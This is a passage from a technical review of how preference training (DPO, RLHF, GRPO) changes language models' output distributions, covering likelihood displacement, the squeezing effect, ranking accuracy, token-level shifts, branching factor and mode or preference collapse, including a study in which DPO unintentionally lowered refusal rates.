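At $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, because "No" was 4.5 times as likely as "Never" and is now 33 times as likely. But the answer at temperature zero has changed from "No" to "Yes".

This example changes only $h$. Real training also adjusts the unembeddings, and Razin and colleagues prove that with one prompt and one-token answers, adjusting those alone can never lower the preferred token's probability. Whether that probability falls in real training depends on whether the change in $h$ or the change in the unembeddings has the larger effect. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" had a component of 0.16 along the unembedding of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. Training on that pair therefore moves $h$ mostly at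 right angles to the unembedding of "No".

Training on other prompts in the dataset can make the preferred answer's probability fall further. The prompts' hidden embeddings almost always have positive inner products with one another, so training the model to output "Yes" for other prompts tends to raise the probability of "Yes" for this one too.

### Whole answers and refusals

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues reduce the analysis to a single number per pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

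$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means the answers are more similar and predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's likelihood. The formula has the same form as the condition on gradients above, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training.

To test it, they sorted the pairs in two public preference datasets by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained three models separately on each group. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on the highest-scoring pairs made the preferred answers much less likely, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement. High-scoring pairs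 often had a longer rejected answer, because hidden embeddings mostly have positive inner products and a longer answer adds more of them to the score.

The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when it is used to increase refusals. Razin and colleagues tested this on two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to each of several hundred unsafe prompts, and a refusal was preferred if either answer was one. After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on those prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

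For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the pairs resembled one that prefers "No" to "Never". Making the rejected refusal less likely also made the preferred one less likely, and compliant answers became more likely. Training only on pairs of two compliant answers did the same damage. Refusals were measured at a temperature of 0.7, so these aren't rates for greedy decoding. But refusals fell from three quarters of sampled answers to one third, so the greedy answer probably changed for many prompts as well.

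They then tried three changes to the training:

| Training | Preferred answer, Gemma-2B-IT | Preferred answer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own pairs | −59.2 nats | −48.1 nats | fell sharply |
| The same, with a likelihood term added | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
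| DPO on the 5% of the model's own pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose by more than with the likelihood term |

The filtering used a length-corrected version of CHES. The 5% comes to about 18 pairs, most of which contain a refusal and a compliant answer. Fewer updates alone would leave the refusal rate roughly unchanged, so the rise suggests that the choice of pairs mattered.

The last row is the most informative for greedy decoding. After filtering, the preferred answers still lost a lot of probability, but the model refused more often, so the lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. A fall in the preferred answer's log-probability is therefore an unreliable sign of failure on its own, and a rise doesn't prove success. To find out what happened, someone has to look at which answers gained probability.

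Displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary chat training, where many answers are acceptable and DPO has a good record. It is more harmful in mathematics because few answers to a problem are correct, so nearly any displacement moves probability to wrong ones. Several groups have reported that DPO lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied the downward push by itself. When training lowers a token's log-probability by changing the scores directly, it lowers that token's score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's current probability. A token at 0.70 therefore gets a much larger rise than one at 0.25. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the token at 0.25 is less likely than before, although training was not trying to lower it.

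The table follows three tokens with free scores through one update of step size 1.

| Update | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Push the third down | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Push the first down | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Push the third down and the second up | 50% | 49% | 1% |

Lowering the probability of an unlikely token moves probability to the token that was already most likely. This is called the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland prove that, in simple models, the most likely of the remaining tokens always gains. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the lowered token is less likely. Lowering the most likely token doesn't cause this problem, because the other tokens share the probability it loses.

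The final row shows what DPO does to one-token answers. DPO pushes one answer up and the other down in the same step, and the side effects on the other tokens' scores cancel exactly. The second token gains, so the first loses probability even though its score stays the same. In the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analysed, the preferred answer never becomes less likely, so Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the whole cause of displacement.

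Longer answers lose this protection. Once the preferred and rejected answers diverge, their later tokens have different contexts. Training pushes down the rejected answer's later tokens with no upward push to offset it, so squeezing can occur there. This can also lower the preferred answer's probability, because the contexts share parameters in a real network. If each context had its own independent scores, the preferred answer would be unaffected, since its own tokens get only upward pushes. The two accounts therefore fit together reasonably well. Similarity between the answers explains which pairs cause a fall, and squeezing explains why the probability often ends up with whatever was already most likely.

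(Some later papers use the two terms interchangeably. A preferred answer can fall without squeezing, as OLMo-1B's "No" did, and squeezing can occur while the preferred answer rises.)

### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland also tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer during training. They used small open models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they regularly measured the average log-probability of the preferred answers, the rejected answers, paraphrases of both and several kinds of unrelated text.

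During DPO, the probability of everything on that list fell. It fell faster for the rejected answers than for the preferred ones, so the margin between them grew and the loss improved as intended. It also fell faster for ChatGPT's paraphrases of the preferred answers than for the originals. This counts against the idea that the probability had merely moved to other wordings of the same answer, at least for the wordings tested.

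During direct preference optimisation, the model's most probable tokens became more probable. The summed log-probability of the top next token at each position in the preferred answer rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred answers themselves from −130 to −90.

The −63 is measured by following the text of the preferred answer and taking, at every step, the token greedy decoding would choose next. Real greedy decoding continues from its own choices, so the −63 isn't the log-probability of anything the model would write. It is still close to what matters at temperature zero. Along the path of the preferred answer, the top tokens gained 50 nats while the answer's own tokens lost probability, so on average the preferred answer fell further behind the greedy choice. Ren and Sutherland suggest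 that this sharpening also explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO runs. They found that the preferred answer's probability declines more if the supervised stage before DPO is longer, which fits the theory, since that stage makes the distribution more peaked.

### Remedies

**On-policy pairs.** An answer the model has just sampled is usually more probable than one from another source, so lowering its probability causes less squeezing. This agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that on-policy data helps preference training. But on-policy pairs can still cause displacement. They did in the refusal experiment, where the pairs came from the model being trained, and human-labelled pairs, most of them from other models, worked far better. Two samples from one model are often versions of the same answer, and a high CHES score links such similar pairs to displacement. Both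 theories imply that pairs work best when the rejected answer is likely and clearly different from the preferred one.

One remedy is to add a likelihood term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, to the loss. This adds $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$ to the rate at which the preferred answer's log-probability grows, where $g_w$ is the gradient of that log-probability, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes the answer more likely. In the refusal experiment, where Razin and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each model, the term raised refusals, but less than filtering did. The term also trains the model to imitate everything else about the preferred answers, including their faults. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits this imitation by adding a penalty only when the preferred answer's probability drops below its value under the reference model.

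**Training on both answers first.** Ren and Sutherland propose something that sounds perverse: before DPO, fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones. The rejected answer then starts DPO near the top of the distribution, where a downward push does less harm. In their test, the log-probability of the greedy tokens dropped at the start of DPO and then rose more slowly than usual. They also had two language models compare the answers with those from the standard recipe:

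| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The method performs slightly worse at first, as expected of a model trained on bad answers, but later does better. The two judges' estimates of the gain differ a lot, and the models were small.

More recent proposals change how strongly the rejected answer affects the update. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives a low probability. The loss on a pair containing one is small, but the gradient from the rejected answer can remain disproportionately large and noisy. If this explanation is right, preference optimisation is sound in principle, and the natural fix is to shrink that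 part of the gradient when the rejected answer is already unlikely.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser but not the loss. It finds that lowering the rejected answer's probability makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each update from a nearby point where the loss is higher, which discourages movement into sharply curved regions. According to the paper's derivation, this weakens squeezing.

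Removing the downward push would stop squeezing, but the push may also help the model generalise. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO update into its upward and downward parts and checks whether each one moves the model toward where it ends up after training. Early in training, the upward part did, while the downward part moved the model away. Later, the downward part helped to shape the model's behaviour on prompts unlike the training data. The paper suggests that this may be one reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. If so, starting with a weak downward push and strengthening it during training would make more sense than removing it.

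### Downward pushes in on-policy reinforcement learning

GRPO and similar algorithms also push down answers with negative advantages. In the basic version, the advantages in a batch add up to zero, so the side effects on other scores cancel at the first token, where all the answers share the same context, as they do for a DPO pair. They no longer cancel after the answers diverge. Squeezing is mild for most tokens in a sampled answer because they were likely when sampled, but a long answer sampled at $T=1$ will contain some unlikely ones. If the answer scores badly, training pushes those tokens down, which shifts probability towards the tokens that were already most likely.

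A failed solution to a mathematics problem may contain many of the same steps as a correct one. Because the model uses the same parameters for both, lowering the failed solution's probability can also lower the correct one's. Huang and colleagues' gradient measurements are consistent with this, but the researchers compared only correct solutions, so extending their findings to failed ones is a guess.

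The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing from DPO to GRPO. It notes that GRPO's effective learning rate varies from token to token and that the training answers change at every iteration, so a score computed once for a fixed dataset, such as CHES, would soon be out of date. It instead proposes an influence score for each token, which identifies harmful tokens before the update. A developer could then exempt those tokens from the penalty applied to the rest of the answer.

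## What measurements show about trained models' most likely outputs

Preference training can make a different token or answer the most likely one, or it can keep the same one on top and widen its lead over the alternatives. Only the first changes what greedy decoding returns. A wider lead makes samples at ordinary temperatures more like the greedy output. Researchers have measured both changes in released models, usually with separate methods.

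### How often models rank the preferred answer higher

Any preference dataset can be used to test whether a model's most likely answer is the preferred one. The model's ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues tested a range of open models on six datasets. On most of the datasets, the preference-tuned models scored below 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The table gives their results on AlpacaFarm. The ideal scores in the table are what perfect training would achieve under their vote-share formula, taking the median over five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10.

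| Model | Length-normalised | Ideal | Raw | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The raw score uses the probability of the whole answer. It falls below 50% largely because preferred answers tend to be longer and therefore less probable. The length-normalised score corrects for this by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. But nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised distribution, so that score doesn't describe what the model would write. The two scores can differ greatly. On a test set of Reddit comments, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 23% raw and 44% normalised.

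The ideal scores are probably too high. AlpacaFarm has four raters per pair, and Chen and colleagues treated a unanimous vote as if about 99.9% of people preferred the answer. If 80% of people prefer an answer, four raters will all choose it 41% of the time, so the calculation greatly overstates the preference in many of those pairs. The $\beta$ used to train a released model is also often unknown. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they can't explain why the models do little better than chance.

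A comparison that needs no ideal score is more telling. Chen and colleagues' appendix lists the same models before and after tuning, and the scores hardly differ. These are for the test set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness:

| Before → after | Length-normalised | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 7B Chat | 52.1% → 52.0% | 46.3% → 46.2% |
| Gemma 7B → Gemma 7B IT | 51.9% → 52.5% | 46.5% → 46.7% |
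| Tulu 2 7B → Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 51.8% → 51.4% | 46.7% → 46.1% |
| Zephyr 7B SFT → Zephyr 7B DPO | 49.5% → 50.9% | 46.2% → 46.5% |

With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so none of these changes is clearly distinguishable from sampling noise. The last two rows show the effect of DPO alone, because the "before" model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

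One dataset, a set of synthetic instructions, did produce high scores. Llama 2 7B Chat reached 94.5% on it after length normalisation, but the base model reached 93.6%, so preference training had added almost nothing. Scores were lowest on UltraFeedback, where a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order to score a point. No model scored above 3.5%, which is below the 4.2% expected from guessing.

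### Why DPO corrects so few rankings

Released models may never have trained on the pairs in these tests, so Chen and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF themselves and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. They used GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three runs of each. The loss fell steadily, but mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. By the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

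The arithmetic of the loss explains how this can happen. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected answer by $c$ nats, which makes that answer $e^c$ times as probable as the preferred one. The DPO loss on the pair can then be written as

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}+c\right)\right)$$

The trained model ranks the pair correctly when the log ratio inside the brackets is zero or more, which happens exactly when the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta=0.1$ the thresholds are:

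| Reference model's lean toward the rejected answer | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Majority that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| −10 nats (already correct) | 1.31 | 27% |
| 0 nats | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 nat | 0.64 | 52% |
| 10 nats | 0.31 | 73% |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 99.3% |

DPO starts with a loss of 0.69 on every pair. For a pair in the 10-nat row, it has to make the preferred answer 22,000 times as probable relative to the rejected one before the order changes. Length alone can produce a lean of 50 nats toward the rejected answer, since at half a nat per token the preferred answer needs only 100 extra tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

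The last column of the table gives the vote share at which the ideal model would change the order. These thresholds suggest a milder reading than Chen and colleagues' view that the objective is badly suited to correcting rankings. The ideal model would also leave some of the uncorrected pairs in the wrong order, such as one with a 75% majority and a lean of 50 nats. But by Chen and colleagues' own estimates, it would put most pairs in the right order, so incomplete training must account for a large part of the other uncorrected pairs.

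Changing the loss function doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, trains the model to raise the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one by a fixed $1/(2\tau)$ nats over the reference model on every pair, where the developer chooses $\tau$. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5 nats. If the rejected answer is 6 nats more likely under the reference model, it will still be 1 nat more likely when the IPO loss reaches zero.

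### Ranking accuracy and what a model writes

Developers more often report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. Unlike ranking accuracy, win rate is measured on answers the model has written. Chen and colleagues tracked both measures while training Pythia-2.8B with DPO, with GPT-4 judging 500 answers at a time.

At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out data was still improving. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied how much the reference model's ranking counted in the loss. The two measures moved together when it counted for more than in ordinary DPO. They speculate that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

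*AMaPO* (2025), which proposes another variant of DPO, uses ranking accuracy as its main measure because win rates are expensive and awkward to track during training. It cites Chen and colleagues for the claim that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence. Ranking accuracy is a reasonable measure early in a run, but a developer who picked the checkpoint where it was highest could end up with a model that writes worse answers.

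Other training methods may do better at ranking. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) compares methods that learn from ranked lists of answers, and training with any of them brought the model's ordering closer to the target order. The proposed method, f-RPO, also won more often than its competitors when judges compared the models' written answers. Learning from preferences therefore doesn't have to produce the low scores that Chen and colleagues found. However, a better ordering of the whole list can still leave the same answer at the top.

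For temperature zero, the bigger limitation is that ranking accuracy uses a fixed set of answers, most of which came from other models or from people on Reddit and Stack Exchange. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer in a pair a log-probability of −300 nats and the rejected one −280. It ranks the pair incorrectly, but it will practically never write either answer. Its greedy answer might have a log-probability of −60 and be better than both. We would learn just as little about the greedy answer if the model ranked the pair correctly. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. The released chat models they tested also date from 2023 and early 2024 and have about 7 billion parameters. They ran their own DPO experiments on a single dataset.

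### Which greedy tokens change

A direct test of the greedy output would ask whether the model before training would have chosen the same tokens. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did this for 1,000 prompts, as follows:

1. Generate an answer from the aligned model (one that has had instruction or preference training) by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, give the base model the prompt and the aligned model's answer up to that point.
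3. Find where the aligned model's next token comes in the base model's ranking of all tokens.

They call a position unshifted if the token is also the base model's first choice, marginal if it is the second or third choice, and shifted if it is lower. With Llama 2 7B as the base model and Llama 2 7B Chat as the aligned one, the shares were:

| Position | Rank of the chosen token in the base model | Share |
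|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

At more than three quarters of positions, the base model would have chosen the same token as the aligned model. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Thank", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot". In one example, the aligned model answered a question about dogs with "Chihuahua", and both that word and the facts about the breed's weight and length came at unshifted positions. *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), a web page by the same researchers, puts stylistic tokens at about 5–8% of positions.

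The changes were also concentrated near the start of an answer. After roughly the first five tokens, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. Toward the end, the base model's probability for the chosen token could approach 100%.

Lin and colleagues take this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that alignment mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. To test this further, they gave base models a system prompt and three worked examples in the style of a chat assistant. The base version of Llama 2 70B, with its weights unchanged, matched or beat Llama 2 70B Chat in their evaluation. A prompt can evidently change the greedy output a lot too.

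Of the three aligned models that Lin and colleagues compared with their base models, only Llama 2 7B Chat had gone through RLHF. The other two, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, had only supervised fine-tuning, and they showed similarly few shifted positions and many of the same shifted words. Without a version of Llama 2 Chat from just before its RLHF stage, we can't tell which of its shifts RLHF caused.

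### How one token can redirect an answer

The unshifted share of 77.7% measures how often the two models agree on the next token when the base model is given the aligned model's text, not how similar their own answers would be. If the base model were generating its own answer, it would choose a different token at the first disagreement, and every later token would have a different context. If disagreements were spread evenly and independently, only 8% of answers would get through ten tokens without one, and fewer than 1% would get through twenty. In practice the early tokens change most, so the two greedy answers should diverge even sooner.

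A small change in probabilities can reverse a model's output at temperature zero. In a hypothetical example, a base model answers a borderline request with an opening "Sure" 55% of the time and "Sorry" 45% of the time, and training swaps the two figures. The KL divergence of that change is 0.02 nats. Refusals would rise from 45% to 55% at $T=1$, but from 0% to 100% at temperature zero.

Training can reverse the meaning of the greedy answer by changing only the model's choice of first token. The models before and after training might both continue "Sure" with help and "Sorry" with an apology, but start with different words. Lin and colleagues' method would then find one change in an answer of perhaps a hundred tokens.

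*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, provides evidence that a few tokens can matter a great deal. Its models were trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics problems, not human feedback. The team compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at every position in the trained model's answers. Under SimpleRL, a fairly conservative training recipe, more than 98% of positions had almost no change. Under DAPO, a less constrained recipe with no KL penalty, more than 83% still had almost no change, so the penalty can't be the only reason that changes are sparse. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions.

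At the positions that changed substantially, the trained model's top token was already the base model's top token about 30% of the time. It was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL, so reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that the base model had ranked second or third. DAPO also overturned some of the base model's confident choices, whereas SimpleRL mainly changed positions where the base model had been uncertain.

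The team then swapped tokens between the two models on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In one setup, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. In the other, the models switched roles.

| Model writing most of the answer | Tokens changed by the swaps, per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
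|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with SimpleRL tokens | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, with base tokens | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base, with DAPO tokens | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, with base tokens | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model all of SimpleRL's improvement, or to take it away. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the result didn't depend on a single token. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a reader but led to different reasoning.

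These experiments used sampling rather than temperature zero, and they tested math problems, which have right answers that most chat prompts lack. But they weaken the inference that a change is superficial because it affects few tokens. The number of changed tokens measures how often training altered the model's next choice, and one altered choice can matter more than hundreds of unaltered ones.

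### How much sharper the distribution becomes

None of the measurements so far show how much probability the top token has. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. If $H$ is the entropy of a model's answers to a prompt, in nats, and $N$ is their length in tokens, the branching factor is

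$$B=\exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

A model that always chose evenly among 12 tokens would have a branching factor of 12. A model that chose evenly between two tokens at every fourth step, and had only one possible token at the others, would have a branching factor of about 1.2.

Aligned Llama models had estimated branching factors 2 to 5 times lower than their base models, based on 50 samples per prompt on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. The difference was largest at the beginning of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Alignment had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

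The gap between base and aligned models varies with the setting. On science questions with worked examples in the prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, Llama 3 70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its instruction-tuned version had one of 1.28. The reduced temperature and strongly directive prompt had already concentrated the base model's probability on a few continuations, so alignment could lower the branching factor only slightly.

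The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in base models as well as aligned ones, and even when the prompt is a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. They conclude that the text a model has already generated narrows its later choices, while alignment lowers the overall branching factor and makes the early fall steeper. Comparing a short answer from one model with a long answer from another would confuse the effect of length with the effect of alignment.

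A low branching factor still allows a huge number of answers. If it stayed at 1.2 for 100 tokens, the model would have the equivalent of 83 million equally likely answers. Greedy decoding and sampling would agree at most steps but still usually produce different complete answers.

The measure has several weaknesses. It counts two wordings of the same idea as two branches, so it can't distinguish less varied wording from less varied content. It depends on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes comparisons between model families unreliable. Yang and colleagues also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, so any step where one token exceeds 90% counts as having no alternatives. The true distributions are therefore somewhat broader than the figures suggest, in both base and aligned models.

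The more basic limitation for temperature zero is that a branching factor doesn't identify the most likely token. Lowering a model's sampling temperature reduces its branching factor without changing its greedy output. Alignment could do the same, or it could make a different token the most likely and concentrate probability on it.

An experiment with "nudging" suggests that the two changes often go together. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, but whenever its top token had a low probability, a much smaller aligned model supplied one word. Most of these interventions came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped because it already had predictable continuations for an assistant's opening words. Once training has changed the opening, then, much of the sharpness comes from the base model's existing predictions, which agrees with Lin and colleagues'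 finding that later tokens hardly shift.

### Which stage of training does the sharpening

"Alignment" in these comparisons covers every stage between the base model and the finished chat model. Yang and colleagues could measure the stages separately for a few open models, using story-writing prompts.

| Training pipeline | Fall during supervised fine-tuning | Fall during preference training |
|---|---|---|
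| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% (DPO) |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% (DPO) |
| RLHFlow and OpenRLHF | 42% (4.05 to 2.35) | about 8% (2.35 to 2.17, DPO or PPO) |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the sharpening in two of the three pipelines, but its share varied too much to assume a fixed division between the stages. Attributing the whole fall in branching factor between a base model and its chat model to RLHF could easily overstate RLHF's effect by a large margin.

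Iterative DPO reduced the fall. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because it repeatedly updates the reference model and collects preferences on the current model's answers. PPO also trains on the current model's answers, yet it sharpened the distribution about as much as ordinary DPO. Updating the reference model may therefore matter more, but one pipeline is too little evidence to settle this.

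Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) provide the cleanest evidence that RLHF itself reduces variety, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after further training with PPO, on summarising Reddit posts. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at $T=1$. They measured how much the summaries differed in wording, in meaning (using an embedding model) and in logic (by counting how often sentences contradicted or implied one another).

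RLHF made the summaries of a given post much less varied in wording and meaning, but made no clear difference to the measure of logical variety. GPT-4 also preferred the RLHF model's summaries. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern in another family of models, OPT, at several sizes.

In the experiment, a stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and diversity. At the exact optimum, a large enough $\beta$ would restore nearly all of the starting model's diversity, so real PPO runs evidently don't follow the formula for the optimum closely. A developer therefore can't count on a larger $\beta$ to restore diversity.

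The loss of variety may not extend to every task. In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between the RLHF model and the supervised one. They suspect their measures don't work well on long answers, so this result is weak evidence either way.

### The dispute over mode collapse

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse became popular through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 online post by the pseudonymous writer janus. The post described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly all its probability to one answer on prompts where many answers would have been reasonable. At first janus attributed this to RLHF, but later added a correction because OpenAI had trained the model without reinforcement learning, using supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly.

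The correction removed the main evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse, though human ratings had still influenced the training data. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning, did not show the collapse that janus had described. If so, RLHF was not an especially strong cause, and supervised fine-tuning could produce the effect by itself.

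Kirk and colleagues found that adding RLHF to a supervised model reduces variety further, but they didn't compare that reduction with the one supervised fine-tuning had already caused. Their results are therefore consistent with the stage-by-stage branching factors, which show that each stage sharpened the distribution and that the supervised stage often sharpened it more.

janus's idea also had a stronger form, in which a model drifts toward one style of output whatever the prompt. To test it, Kirk and colleagues took one summary from each of many different posts and measured how much they varied. The RLHF model's summaries were slightly more alike than the supervised model's. Choosing the best of 16 samples from the supervised model with the same reward model didn't have this effect, so the reward model alone doesn't explain it. Kirk and colleagues call this the first rigorous demonstration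 of such a collapse under RLHF. The difference was much smaller than the one between summaries of a single post, however, and it falls well short of a model that says the same thing to everyone.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, question whether the variety lost in alignment was useful. They attribute much of the loss to two changes. Aligned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful text, which had added variety to the base model's answers without making them more useful. Aligned models also write longer answers, each combining information that a base model would spread over several. Suppose five samples from a base model each recommend a different treatment for a sore back, and every sample from the aligned model lists all five. The aligned samples are nearly identical, but a reader learns more from any one of them.

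This helps greedy decoding on questions whose answers can be combined, because a single output may then contain most of what several samples would. It probably explains less of Kirk and colleagues' result, since a short summary has little room for material from several others. It doesn't help when the user wants one name for a cat or one opening line for a story, because the model has to pick one, and at temperature zero everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same one.

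## When the peak sits on an answer people do not want

Even if training makes the answer with the highest reward the most likely one, and greedy decoding returns it, people may not want that answer. The reward is one number per answer, so it can't show that raters disagreed, and it can also be wrong.

### How a split vote becomes one answer

If the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers and 60% of people prefer the first, the vote-share formula gives odds of $(3/2)^{10}$ in favor of the first answer at the optimum for $\beta=0.1$. The trained model then gives the first answer about 98% of the time and the second about 2%. Greedy decoding always gives the first.

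| Vote for the first answer | Its probability at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 100% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, which means raising vote shares to the tenth or hundredth power. They imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum would give the minimum wage more than 99.99%. (With more than two options the result needs a stronger assumption, the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices from a longer list.)

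Some released models are about this concentrated. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that over 94% of calls returned the same option when every option should have been equally likely. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models are more varied than their target on some datasets.

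Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, where minority preferences have almost no effect on what the model writes. They attribute it more to the reference model than to the exponent. When they sampled two answers to a prompt, the reference model very often gave one of them nearly all of the pair's probability, and RLHF would leave that imbalance unchanged if the vote were evenly divided.

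### Two ways to keep the minority

Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, separates the two parts of the KL penalty. The pull toward the reference model keeps the weight $\beta$, but the variety bonus gets a weight of its own, here written $\kappa$. The optimum is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\kappa}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\kappa}\right)$$

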